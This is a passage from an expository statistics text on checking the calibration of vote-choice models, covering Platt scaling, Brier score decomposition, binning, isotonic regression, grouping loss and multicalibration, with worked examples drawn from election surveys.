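Hare and Kutsuris corrected the S-shape with Platt scaling, which John Platt invented for support vector machines because they output scores on no particular scale. *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, gives the formula 1/(1 + exp(Af + B)), where f is the score and A and B are the numbers that make the known outcomes as likely as possible. Platt also replaced the outcomes 1 and 0 with values slightly inside that range, which keeps the fit from becoming too extreme when there are few cases.

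If the model already produces a probability p, its logit takes the place of the score:

new probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁ × logit(p)))

This is the same regression that gives the calibration slope, β₁, which is above 1 for an underconfident model. If β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 1.5, a prediction of 0.70 becomes 0.78 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.012. The predictions stay in the same order, so AUC doesn't change. The scikit-learn guide says that Platt scaling works best for small samples and for underconfident models with similar errors for high and low predictions, which describes the ensemble well. It also recommends fitting β₀ and β₁ on data not used to fit the model, because the model's predictions are too good on the data it was fitted to.

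After Platt scaling, the ensemble's skill score rose from 0.33 to 0.38 and the baseline's from 0.17 to 0.18. Neither AUC changed.

### Why a skill score is not a measure of calibration

Hare and Kutsuris measure discrimination with AUC and calibration with the Brier skill score. In their table of metrics, they write that Brier scores measure how well predictions are "calibrated with the observed outcome", and they take the scores of 0.33 and 0.17 as confirmation that the ensemble is the better calibrated of the two.

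A model with a higher skill score isn't necessarily better calibrated. Models B and C are both perfectly calibrated, but their skill scores are 0.078 and 0.762, and the whole difference comes from resolution. A miscalibrated model can also score much higher than a calibrated one. If we change C's predictions from 0.04 and 0.96 to 0.10 and 0.90, they are wrong by six points for 900 of the 1,000 voters, but the skill score only falls to 0.749, which is still far above B's.

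The swing-voter results suggest a different reading. Platt scaling keeps different predictions different, so it doesn't change resolution, and any gain in skill must come from lower miscalibration. The ensemble gained about 0.05 and the baseline about 0.01, so the ensemble had about five times as much of the miscalibration that Platt scaling can remove. The baseline may have had more of other kinds, given its erratic curve. With a base rate of 13%, a gain of 0.05 means the predictions were typically off by seven or eight percentage points. The ensemble was the better model because it was better at separating swing voters from others, and its lead in skill grew from 0.16 to 0.20 after Platt scaling was applied to both.

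The figures for the ensemble's component methods fit this too. The method with the largest weight had an AUC of 0.89, almost equal to the full ensemble's, but a skill score of only 0.18. The regression with interactions had a lower AUC, 0.85, but a higher skill score, 0.23.

The skill score is informative about calibration in two cases. One is a comparison of the same model before and after recalibration, as in the rise from 0.33 to 0.38, because nothing else has changed. The other is a negative score. Resolution can't be below zero, so a negative score means the model is miscalibrated. When Hare and Kutsuris fitted the ensemble on only basic demographics and political knowledge and interest, its AUC was 0.74 and its skill score was −0.02. Like model D, it ranked people far better than chance but did worse than giving everyone 13%. By Stern's shortcut for calibrated models, an AUC of 0.74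 at this base rate should correspond to a skill score of roughly 0.08.

A low Brier score is commonly misread as a sign of good calibration. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the Brier score as an influential calibration metric on which 0 means perfect calibration and 1 complete miscalibration, though it notes that the score also reflects accuracy. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, includes "a low Brier score indicates good calibration" among five common mistakes in medical research. The scikit-learn guide warns that a model with a lower Brier score may be worse calibrated but have much more discriminatory power.

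### What a single number hides

Critics of overall scores can point to the swing that barely changed AUC, in which R gained ten points in each of model B's groups. The swing left B's Brier score at 0.2304 and its log loss unchanged. Miscalibration rose from 0 to 0.01, but the election also became more lopsided, which lowered the uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.24, and the two changes canceled out. The skill score does fall, from 0.078 to 0.04, but a pollster couldn't tell from that alone whether the model had become biased or had merely got worse at separating voters. The separate parts of the Brier score show that it had become biased.

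Even without such a coincidence, the Brier score changes little in response to errors that matter a great deal to pollsters. Because it squares errors, a prediction that is 10 points off adds only 0.01. Adding three points to all of B's predictions raises the Brier score only from 0.2304 to 0.2313, but it raises R's estimated vote share from 50% to 53%. The score also doesn't show whether the errors are mostly in the same direction. Hoessly simulated 1,000 cases whose true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1. The median Brier score was 0.176 both when predictions were 10 points too high for nearly everyone and when they were 10 points too high or too low at random. The estimated vote share would be almost ten points too high in the first case but accurate in the second.

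Brier scores from different elections aren't comparable, because some elections are easier to predict. In a state where R wins 90% of the vote, giving everyone 0.90 yields a Brier score of 0.09, much better than B's, without distinguishing between voters. In Hoessly's medical example, predictions of osteoporosis, which 7% of the sample had, were 10 points too high and still scored 0.064, while perfect probabilities for smoking scored a worse 0.168.

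The skill score adjusts for the base rate, but the base rate may be too easy a benchmark. Siegert recommends comparing a forecast with whatever people would use if they didn't have it. He tested forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities. Their resolution was 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run average, but 0.043 against a simple forecast based on the previous summer. A campaign already has the voter file, so its natural benchmark is party registration. Model C has a skill score of 0.762 against the base rate, but if its three groups are again the registration groups, its skill against party registration is zero.

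### How the parts depend on the bins

Reporting miscalibration and resolution separately addresses most of these complaints, but for real models these parts are harder to estimate than the Brier score itself. Analysts can compute the score without bins, but Murphy's parts require groups of voters with the same prediction, so analysts usually use the bins of the calibration plot instead.

For the five-bin example from earlier, with 490 R voters out of 1,000, the miscalibration is 0.0022, the resolution is 0.0595 and the uncertainty is 0.2499. Merging the two lowest bins into one and the two highest into another lowers the resolution to 0.0538, although the model and the votes are the same. If instead each voter has a different prediction and is alone in a bin, every observed frequency is 0 or 1. The resolution then equals the uncertainty, its highest possible value, and the entire Brier score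 counts as miscalibration, even if the predictions are random numbers.

With bins, the parts may also fail to add up to the model's Brier score. The five-bin figures add up to 0.1926, which is the score the model would get if each voter's prediction were replaced by the average prediction in their bin. The model's actual score may be higher or lower, depending on how the predictions vary within bins. Siegert avoids this gap by calculating miscalibration as the score of the original predictions minus the score of the recalibrated ones, which counts any leftover as miscalibration. Other researchers have counted it as resolution. Dimitriadis and colleagues also use subtraction, but an algorithm chooses the bins instead of the analyst.

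Chance inflates the parts of the score, as it does the expected calibration error. With these five bins and 1,000 voters, a perfectly calibrated model would show a miscalibration of about 0.0009 on average, which is two-fifths of the 0.0022 in the example. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* points out that the decomposition of a sample is too optimistic about the score that recalibration could achieve, because it uses the same outcomes to recalibrate the predictions and to score them.

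## What a plot close to the diagonal can hide

A calibration plot can look good for reasons that have little to do with the model. The points may lie near the diagonal by luck, or because of where the analyst set the bin edges. Errors in opposite directions may cancel among voters with the same prediction. Or the analyst may have made the plot with the same voters used to fit the model.

### Too few voters

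Suppose a bin holds 50 voters, each with a predicted probability of 0.50 of voting R. If the model is calibrated, the number of R votes varies like the number of heads in 50 coin flips. The standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points, so the frequency falls within 14 points of 0.50 about 95% of the time. An observed frequency of 0.40 is therefore consistent with calibration.

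If a model predicts 0.50 for a bin of 50 voters, an observed frequency of 0.50 is only weak evidence that the prediction is right. Even if 60% of such voters choose R, the point will land inside the consistency bar, which runs from 0.36 to 0.64, about three times in four. With 500 voters in the bin, the bar shrinks to between 0.456 and 0.544, and the same ten-point error would put the point outside it more than 99% of the time. A plot with every point inside its bar can therefore mean that the model is calibrated or that the sample is too small to show otherwise.

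At a prediction of 0.50, a bin needs about 400 voters for a margin of error of 5 points either way, and about 1,070 for a margin of 3 points. Ten bins of the larger size would need over 10,000 held-out voters. If a survey has 2,000 Republican and Democratic voters and the analyst holds out a fifth of them, as Kim and Zilinsky did with their data, ten equal bins hold 40 voters each. The margin in the middle of the plot is then about 15 points either way.

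Many bins create the opposite problem, because even a calibrated model will have a few points outside their error bars, as on a binned residual plot. With ten bins, the chance of at least one such point is already about 40%.

When the plot shows a continuous curve, a consistency band replaces the bars. The analyst simulates votes in the same way but draws the whole curve each time, and the band at each predicted probability is the range that contains, say, 90% of the simulated curves. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, tested such bands on simulated data and found that 90% bands were generally accurate or slightly too wide. The 90% applies to each probability separately, so a calibrated model's curve can easily fall outside the band at some point.

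A claim that a model is calibrated should rest on a confidence band, which shows how large an error is still consistent with the votes. If the band runs from 0.47 to 0.53 at a prediction of 0.50, any miscalibration there is probably under three points. If it runs from 0.36 to 0.64, the votes don't support the claim, however close the curve is to the diagonal.

### The choice of bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan's main example of how the choice of bins can change a calibration plot is a set of 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016. The forecasts came from a European weather model with a statistical correction. They drew the plot with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different results. The ten-bin version spikes sharply upward at a forecast of about 0.25. With 86 forecasts, ten bins average about nine days each, so a single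 rainy day moves a typical point by 11 percentage points. Changing the number of bins also shifts their edges, which puts many days in a different bin.

Larger samples reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Xenopoulos and colleagues plotted one model's predictions in two ways. The model looked well calibrated with equal-count bins, but equal-width bins suggested that it was miscalibrated for predictions between 0.5 and 0.9. An analyst could make a mediocre model look calibrated by trying several versions of the plot and publishing the best-looking one. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* makes the same complaint about binned calibration errors, where an arbitrary choice "enables the analyst to fudge results", on purpose or by accident. It adds that this is especially awkward when a regulator wants one standard for everybody.

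A partial remedy is to draw the plot with several different bin counts and trust only the features that appear in every version. Dimitriadis and colleagues prefer to let an algorithm choose the bins.

### Letting the votes choose the bins

The method is isotonic regression, which fits the rising staircase that some analysts also use for recalibration. It assumes only that voters with higher predictions are at least as likely to choose R as voters with lower ones. The usual way to compute it is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* describes the algorithm for patients, and the steps are the same for voters. The algorithm sorts the voters by prediction and starts with each voter as a separate group, whose observed frequency is 1 for an R voter and 0 for a D voter. It then finds the first neighboring pair of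 groups in which the group with lower predictions has the higher frequency, merges the two, and gives the merged group the share of its voters who chose R. It repeats this until no such pair is left.

Here are the steps for eight invented voters.

| Predicted probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | D | R | D | D | R | D | R | R |
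| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First merger | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second merger | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third merger | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The voter at 0.20 chose R and the voter at 0.30 chose D, which is the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them into one bin with a frequency of 0.50. That is still higher than the 0 of the voter at 0.40, so the algorithm adds that voter to the bin, and the frequency falls to 1/3. The voters at 0.60 and 0.70 then merge in the same way. After that, the frequencies never fall from left to right, and the algorithm stops. Because the votes determine the bins, two analysts with the same data will get the same plot.

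On these eight votes, no other set of probabilities that never falls as the prediction rises gets a better Brier score, or a better average under any other proper score. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the staircase was also closer to the true frequencies, at every sample size tested, than plots with 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins or with a number of equal-count bins that grew with the sample.

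The uncorrected European forecast for Niamey is the share of 52 weather-model runs that produce rain. The staircase is flat at 12.5% for forecasts of 17% to 38% (9 to 20 runs) and at 48% for forecasts of 40% to 81% (21 to 42 runs). Within each range, a higher forecast didn't mean more frequent rain. The uncorrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the base rate every day.

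If R's support actually dips as predictions rise, for instance because the model misjudges one bloc of voters, the staircase shows a flat stretch instead of the dip. The staircase is also unreliable at its ends. In the table, two R voters at the top are enough to put the observed frequency at 1. The staircase needs a consistency band as much as any other plot does, and Dimitriadis and colleagues compute the band by rerunning the whole algorithm on each set of simulated votes.

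### Plots of cumulative differences

*Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (Tygert, 2020) describes a plot that doesn't use bins. It orders voters from lowest to highest prediction and shows the running total of vote minus prediction, divided by the total number of voters, against the share of voters counted so far. If the model is calibrated, the line fluctuates around zero. The slope over any stretch is the average gap between observed frequency and prediction for those voters.

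We can draw a rough version for the five-bin worked example with 1,000 voters. The lowest bin has 45 R votes where the model expects 30, so after 250 voters the line is at 15/1,000 = 0.015. Its slope over that bin is 0.015/0.25 = 0.06, which is the bin's gap. The line reaches 0.023 after 450 voters, stays level through the middle bin, then falls to 0.016 and 0.003. A line that climbs, levels off and falls back indicates an overconfident model.

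To show how much of this could be chance, Tygert draws a triangle at the start of the line. Its height is √Σp(1−p)/n, the standard deviation of the line's endpoint for a calibrated model. In the example that is 0.013, so the peak of 0.023 is about 1.8 times the triangle's height and doesn't look very remarkable. But the height includes noise from all 1,000 voters, and the line peaks after the first 450. The standard deviation for those 450 alone is 0.008, and the peak is 2.8 times that. The triangle is a rough guide and can understate the evidence of miscalibration near the ends of the range.

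In one of Tygert's simulations with only 100 observations, the ordinary plots became hard to interpret. The cumulative plot still showed about the right error for predictions below 0.2 and above 0.8, and showed that there was too little data to judge the rest. Tygert warns that random walks often appear to drift, so only long, steep stretches of a cumulative plot deserve attention. With more data, the two kinds of plot show much the same thing, and Tygert acknowledges that choosing between them may be a matter of taste.

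### Errors that cancel at the same prediction

A point on the diagonal can hide errors that cancel between groups of voters, and more voters or better bins don't fix this. Model B gives 500 voters a 0.64 probability of voting R, and 320 of them do, so the point is exactly on the diagonal. Suppose 250 of these voters live in cities and 250 in the countryside, and that 125 of the city voters (0.50) and 195 of the rural voters (0.78) vote R. The model's prediction is 14 points too high for city voters and 14 points too low for rural voters, and the errors cancel because (0.50 + 0.78)/2 = 0.64.

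No calibration plot of the whole sample, including the staircase and the cumulative plot, can show this error, because all 500 voters have the same predicted probability. A larger sample would not help. Plotting each half separately shows it. With 250 voters at 0.64, the standard error is 3 points, so a 14-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a starker medical example. A calibrated model assigns a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But it could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do.

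They measure the problem with the grouping loss. If we know a list of facts about each voter, we can compare the model's prediction with the share of R voters among people with exactly those facts. The average Brier score then splits into three parts: the calibration loss from miscalibration, the grouping loss, and an irreducible loss that remains even if we use every fact perfectly. The grouping loss is the variance of those shares among voters who have the same prediction, averaged over all voters. In the example, each half of the upper group is 0.14 from that group's average, so the variance among those 500 voters is 0.14² = 0.0196. The variance among the 500 lower voters is zero if they are all alike, so the grouping loss is the average of the two, 0.0098.

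A model that also used the city-or-country fact would lower the Brier score by exactly the grouping loss, from 0.2304 to 0.2206, and raise the AUC from 0.64 to 0.675. The grouping loss is therefore discrimination the model could have gained by using the listed facts. Its size depends on which facts are on the list, and adding more can never reduce it.

In real data nobody knows the share of R voters for every combination of facts, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide people with similar scores into regions according to their characteristics and measure how much the observed frequencies differ between regions. This is only a lower bound because it misses differences within a region. They also subtract the part caused by binning. If one bin contains voters with scores of 0.60 and 0.68, their frequencies should differ, and the model has already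 predicted that difference. With this method they found grouping loss in neural networks for images and text, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

### Checking many groups at once

One remedy is to draw a plot for each group that matters, but an analyst can't expect calibration in every possible group. One such group is "everyone who voted R", and any predicted probability of voting R below 100% is miscalibrated for those people. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary auditor who waits until the outcomes are known and then finds a group that did better than predicted. The model may have left out some information about these people, or they may have been lucky.

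Their answer is multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated, to within a tolerance α, for every group in a large family that the analyst names in advance. Each group must be identifiable from the data on its members, for example by a combination of four characteristics or by a small decision tree, and must make up a minimum share of the population. Groups can overlap. With α = 0.05 and a family that includes city and country voters at each score, model B fails.

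Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with a set of predictions and repeatedly corrects them for groups where they are wrong. It would move model B's predictions of 0.64 toward 0.50 for city voters and toward 0.78 for country voters. They prove that an existing model can be corrected this way without making its squared error worse. In their basic analysis, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires few extra cases. Tightening the tolerance or including smaller groups requires many more.

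Their motive is fairness, and they use a lender as an example. Members of a poor community are unlikely, on average, to repay a mortgage. A model that gives all of them the same low probability can be calibrated for the community, but those who would have repaid can't get a loan. A vote-choice model does something similar if it gives every registered Democrat in a county a 0.08 probability of voting R without identifying those who have drifted toward R.

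Noise also affects measures of multicalibration, because small groups can have large gaps by chance. In *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), Guy, Haimovich and colleagues at Meta draw a cumulative-difference line for each group and take the distance between its highest and lowest points. They scale this distance down for groups where chance alone would make it large, and report the largest result. When groups have similar predictions, the scaling factor is the square root of the group's share of the voters. The 250 country voters are a quarter of the sample, so their gap of 0.14 counts as 0.07. The same gap among ten voters would count as 0.014. When Guy and colleagues left out the scaling, the measure became noisy.

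Multicalibration protects only the groups that someone chose to include. In *Clustered Calibration*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025) look for other groups automatically. They cluster people by how the model processes them internally, then fit a separate correction for each cluster, pulled toward the overall correction. MRP treats small groups of voters similarly. On six tabular data sets, and on others with images and text, this method matched or improved on a single overall correction in log loss and Brier score, while AUC stayed about the same.

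For most work on votes, checking calibration in a short list of groups is enough. A pollster who will publish figures by race, education, region and party registration should check each of those groups, and a campaign that will visit only rural voters should check rural voters.

### Plots drawn from the fitting data

All of these checks can look better than they should if the analyst runs them on the voters used to fit the model. For logistic regression, some of them are bound to succeed. The predicted total always matches the actual number of R votes, and the match extends to many groups. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the coefficients so that for every predictor x in the model

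Σ x(y − p) = 0,

where the sum runs over the fitting data, y is the vote and p the prediction. If x is 1 for college graduates and 0 for everyone else, the equation makes the predictions add up to the right number among graduates. The same holds for every group that has its own term in the model.

The calibration intercept and slope are equally uninformative here. The logit of the prediction is a weighted sum of the predictors, so it obeys the same equation, and the second regression always returns an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. All of this would be true even if the predictors were random numbers. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, prove a general link between fitting a model by minimizing a score and this kind of average match to the data. The classical result for ordinary least squares is a special case.

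More flexible models can look perfectly calibrated on the data used to fit them, even if they predict new voters poorly. A decision tree that keeps splitting until each voter has their own leaf predicts 1 for every R voter and 0 for every D voter in that data, so its calibration and AUC there are both perfect.

A model can look better calibrated on the data used to fit it than on new cases. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four published models for hospital patients with COVID-19 on patients in low- and middle-income countries. The calibration slopes were 0.85, 0.79, 0.55 and 0.37. Slopes below 1 indicate overconfident predictions, which overfitting would produce, though differences between countries may also explain some of the drop. With a slope of 0.37 and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 0.90 corresponds to an actual risk of about 0.69.

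A plot from the fitting data is still useful, but only for finding problems with the model. If a logistic regression's binned residuals rise and fall in a pattern even for the voters it was fitted to, the model has the wrong form, and new data won't fix that.

Recalibration counts as fitting too. Lavi and colleagues call it circular to adjust predictions within a set of bins and then measure calibration error in the same bins. *MechBBB*, a study that predicts which chemical compounds can pass from the blood into the brain, handles this properly by fitting the recalibration on one set of compounds and judging calibration on two others. It treats the plot for the first set as only descriptive.

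Holding out voters leaves fewer for the plot, which makes it noisier. Cross-validation avoids much of this loss. The analyst splits the survey into five parts, fits the model on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every voter has a prediction from a model fitted without them. The survey of 2,000 then provides 2,000 test cases instead of 400, and the margin of error in the middle of a ten-bin plot falls from 15 points to 7.

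### A well-calibrated score and the wrong gap between groups

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, October 2026) shows how much a low calibration error can conceal, even on held-out data. The study predicts race from people's names instead of predicting vote choice, but the calibration question is the same. The main test data are 10,000 registered voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Both states record the race that voters report when they register, so the predictions can be checked.

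Dasanaike asked a language model to label a sample of names, then trained a simple classifier on those labels to give each voter a probability for each race. In Florida, the classifier had an expected calibration error of 0.03, much lower than the other two methods. The error was 0.10 for the standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census tables of surnames with the racial makeup of a voter's area. It was 0.16 for probabilities that the language model GPT-4o gave directly.

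Dasanaike then used the probabilities to estimate gaps between White voters and each of the other three groups on three outcomes: voting frequently, living in a higher-income neighborhood, and being a registered Democrat. Across two states, that makes 18 gaps. Dasanaike randomly assigned each voter a race according to the classifier's probabilities, calculated the gaps, repeated this 500 times, and combined the results into an interval for each gap.

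| | Turnout and income gaps | Party registration gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contain the true gap | 5 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Average error of the estimate (points) | 6.6 | 24.5 |
| Typical standard error (points) | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The intervals were narrow, and most of them missed the true value. They reflect the uncertainty about each voter's race if the classifier's probabilities are right for the comparison being made, but a small calibration error doesn't guarantee that they are.

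An invented example shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 voters, half Black and half White, and a perfectly calibrated classifier that, like model B, gives 500 of them a 0.64 probability of being Black and the others 0.36. Suppose also that 90% of Black voters and 40% of White voters are registered Democrats, whatever their names. The true gap is 50 points. Among the voters at 0.64, 72% are Democrats, and among those at 0.36, 58% are. If we estimate the Democratic share among Black voters by weighting everyone by their probability of being Black, we get 0.64 × 0.72 + 0.36 × 0.58 = 67%. The same calculation for White voters gives 63%, so the estimated gap is 4 points.

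In this setup, the estimated gap always equals the true gap multiplied by the classifier's Brier skill score, which is 0.078 for B. A classifier with model C's skill score of 0.762 would give an estimated gap of 38 points. All of these classifiers are perfectly calibrated, and how much the gap shrinks depends only on how well they discriminate.

Here too, errors cancel at the same prediction. Among people with a prediction of 0.64, 80% of Democrats are Black, but only 23% of non-Democrats are. The classifier is calibrated for the two groups together but badly wrong for each, and the comparison depends on its accuracy for each. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proves more generally that if the errors in the race probabilities are correlated with the outcome, the weighted estimate is biased even with infinite data. In its lending example, the weighted estimate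 understates the gap if lenders approve Black applicants less often than White ones at every surname and address.

Assigning each person to their most likely race does not reliably solve the problem. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that this method can make a gap look too large or too small. In Dasanaike's data, the language model's labels did give better estimates than the classifier's probabilities, with average errors of 2.1 points on turnout and income and 10.8 on party registration. The language model was also more accurate than the classifier trained on its labels.

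A better remedy is to change the assumption. Weighting by probabilities works if race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same name and location. The BIRDiE method instead assumes that name is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place, which *ℓBISG* (2026) calls often the more credible assumption. BIRDiE with a name-only classifier worked well for party registration, reducing the average error to 4.2 points, but the errors were still 7.4 points for turnout and 6.2 points for neighborhood income. Dasanaike left location out of BIRDiE's model of the outcome, and turnout and neighborhood income vary greatly by place.

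The study doesn't measure how far wrong a vote-choice model would be, and its calibration check was weak because it pooled all races and compared only the classifier's confidence in its predicted race with how often that prediction was right. But the same problem arises when the model predicts votes instead of race. Model B gives city and country voters in its upper group the same 0.64, so an analyst who averages its predictions finds no gap between them, when the true gap is 28 points. The risk is greatest when someone scores a voter file and later compares groups that weren't in the model, such as union members or churchgoers. The model's predictions differ between those groups only as far as the predictors it does include differ, so they miss the rest of the gap. The usual way to recover it is to add the group to the model, as MRP does with the groups it reports on.

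## Whether a low AUC means a poor model or unpredictable voters

A calibrated vote-choice model can have a low AUC because the method misses patterns in the inputs (the facts the model uses about each voter), or because those inputs contain too little information about the vote for any method to do much better.

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) separates error due to a poor model from error due to unpredictable outcomes. It splits a model's squared error in the same way as the Brier score earlier, but with one group for each combination of inputs. If the model predicts p for a group and a share q of the group votes for R, the average of q(1 − q) over all voters is the irreducible error, which only a change in the task, such as adding inputs, can reduce. The average of (p − q)² over all voters is the learning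 error, which also depends on the method and on how many voters the analyst used to fit the model. In a calibrated model, the learning error equals the grouping loss described earlier.

### Why calibration cannot decide between them

Suppose model B's inputs are region, age and sex, and it gives every southern voter 0.64 and every northern voter 0.36. If age and sex make no difference to how people vote within a region, no model can do better with these inputs, and the highest possible AUC is 0.64.

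In another electorate, young men and older women choose R 20 points more often than their region's average, and young women and older men 20 points less often. If the four groups are equally large, these differences cancel within each sex and each age group, so a logistic regression with one term each for region, age and sex makes the same predictions as before. A method that considers combinations of age and sex would predict 0.84 in the south and 0.56 in the north for young men and older women, and 0.44 and 0.16 for young women and older men. This raises the AUC from 0.64 to 0.77.

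Model B is perfectly calibrated in both electorates, and its calibration plot has the same two points on the diagonal in each. To tell the electorates apart, an analyst can fit a more flexible method to the same inputs and compare AUCs on held-out voters. If the AUC rises, the original method was missing something in those inputs, and if it doesn't, the analyst can keep the method and add inputs.

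Hare and Kutsuris's study of swing voters includes both comparisons. With the same 45 inputs, their flexible ensemble had an AUC of 0.90 and the simpler baseline 0.82, so the baseline was missing patterns. The ensemble's AUC also depended on its inputs. It was 0.74 with basic demographics alone, 0.80 with education, religion, gun ownership and similar facts added, and 0.88 with party identification, ideology and issue opinions but no demographics.

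### Kim and Zilinsky's test

Kim and Zilinsky made both comparisons for the vote itself. They fitted random forests and logistic regressions separately for each of the 18 presidential elections from 1952 to 2020, using only survey respondents who reported voting for the Democrat or the Republican. The table shows the average share of votes the models predicted correctly among the 20% of voters held out each time.

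| Inputs | Random forests | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, education, income | 63.9% | 64.5% |
| These five plus religion, region, marital status, home ownership and others | 67.4% | 66.8% |

Random forests can find interactions between inputs that the modeler didn't specify, yet they did no better than logistic regression on the five demographics and barely better on the longer list. This suggests that the method was not the main reason for the low AUC, but a survey of one or two thousand voters may be too small for a forest to find weak interactions.

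Adding party identification, on a seven-point scale, made a far bigger difference. Random forests with party identification and the five demographics never predicted more than 85% of votes correctly before 1992, but generally predicted at least 90% from 1996 on. Issue opinions added only another 0.5 points on average. Adding everything else in the surveys raised accuracy by 7.9 points, but the extra questions included opinions of the candidates, such as whether the 2016 Democratic candidate was honest. People may form these opinions after deciding whom to vote for, so they are of little help in explaining the decision.

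The same voters are therefore hard to predict from demographics but easy to predict from party. The 64% figure shows how weakly demographics are tied to votes, not that voters are unpredictable.

It also doesn't show that the models' probabilities were wrong. Model B is perfectly calibrated and also gets 64% of votes right. Kim and Zilinsky report accuracy, AUC and a third measure of correct classification, none of which tests calibration. For a calibrated model with 64% accuracy in an evenly divided electorate, the AUC must be between 0.64 and 0.74. Model B's AUC is at the bottom of that range because all its predictions are equally far from 0.50.

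### Whether demographics have become more informative

Kim and Zilinsky found no significant upward trend in how accurately demographics predict votes, with either method or either list of demographics, although many commentators believe that American parties have sorted by race, education and age, which should make votes easier to predict. Their best demographic model got 34% of votes wrong in 2020.

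But in a footnote they report that AUC rose by 0.0019 a year (standard error 0.0005), or about 0.13 over 68 years, which is a large change. They emphasize accuracy because researchers rarely classify votes with any threshold other than 50%.

Landslides may explain part of the discrepancy. Richard Nixon won about 62% of the two-party vote in 1972, so guessing Nixon for everyone would have been right about 62% of the time. Guessing Joe Biden for everyone in 2020 would have been right about 52% of the time. An accuracy of 64% therefore takes more discrimination in a close election than in a landslide, and recent elections have been close. The finding that demographics have become no more informative depends on using accuracy. AUC is probably the better measure for this question because it doesn't go up when a model guesses the winner for everyone.

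### Large group differences and weak individual predictions

Demographics can predict individual votes weakly even though every exit poll shows large gaps between groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 voters belong to a minority that gives R only 10% of its votes, while the other 900 give R 54%. The gap is 44 points, but most voters are in the larger group, which is almost evenly split. Someone who knows only which group each voter belongs to can expect to guess at most 576 of the 1,000 votes correctly (90 in the minority and 486 in the larger group), and predictions based on group alone have an AUC of 0.58.

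Kim gives a related explanation in the Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Is Demographic and Geographic Polarization Overstated?* (2021). Tables of votes by group show one characteristic at a time, but each voter has many, and they often predict different votes. Changes over time can also offset each other. Kim and Zilinsky write that between 2012 and 2020 the electorate seems to have become more divided by education but less divided by race. They add that a characteristic can have a growing and statistically significant association with the vote without making a model's predictions accurate.

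Kim also points out that a survey records which group someone belongs to, but not how strongly they identify with it. A union member who thinks of politics in terms of class and one who joined because the job required it look the same in the data.

People tend to read too much into demographic profiles. In *Can citizens guess how other citizens voted based on demographic characteristics?*, Titelman and Lauderdale (2021) showed about 3,400 British people profiles of real voters, each listing ten characteristics. Half of the participants estimated the chance that the person had voted to leave the European Union in 2016, and half estimated the chance that the person had voted Conservative rather than Labour in 2017. The average guess for the Conservatives was 49.8%, close to the actual 51.4%. But many people answered 0% or 100%, and the Brier scores were 0.302 and 0.291, worse than the 0.25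 they would have got by always answering 50%. Like model D, they were right on average but badly overconfident about individuals.

Their guesses were on the correct side of 50% about 56% of the time in both experiments. A logistic regression on the same characteristics was right for 63.4% of the referendum votes and 59.7% of the party votes. Titelman and Lauderdale fitted the regression to the survey that the profiles came from, so its figures may be slightly too high.

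### Ideology compared with demographics

Later work also finds that opinions predict better than demographics. Swatton (2025) describes an analysis of the British Election Study in which models using demographics were not much better than assuming that everyone voted for the largest party. Models using attitudes to redistribution and the European Union did somewhat better. Among models without information about the constituency, only one that used people's past votes was good at identifying supporters of smaller parties.

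*How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) compares logistic regressions that predict which American party a survey respondent identifies with. Issue positions predicted party much better than identity characteristics did, and adding identity characteristics to issue positions improved the predictions only slightly.

Party identification is usually an even stronger predictor. In a vote-choice model from *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), randomly shuffling respondents' party identification lowered accuracy by about 31 percentage points, roughly four times as much as shuffling their ages. Kim and Zilinsky found that issue positions typically predicted votes less well than party identification, though the gap has narrowed as partisans' opinions have grown closer to their parties' positions.

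### The limit that the inputs set

For any set of inputs there is a highest possible AUC, which comes from ranking voters by q, the true share of R voters among people with the same inputs. *How accurate can genetic predictions be?* calculates such a limit for diseases from the average risk and the proportion of the variation in risk that genes explain. The AUC formula for calibrated models gives a simple version for an evenly divided electorate:

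highest possible AUC = ½ + √(V/3)

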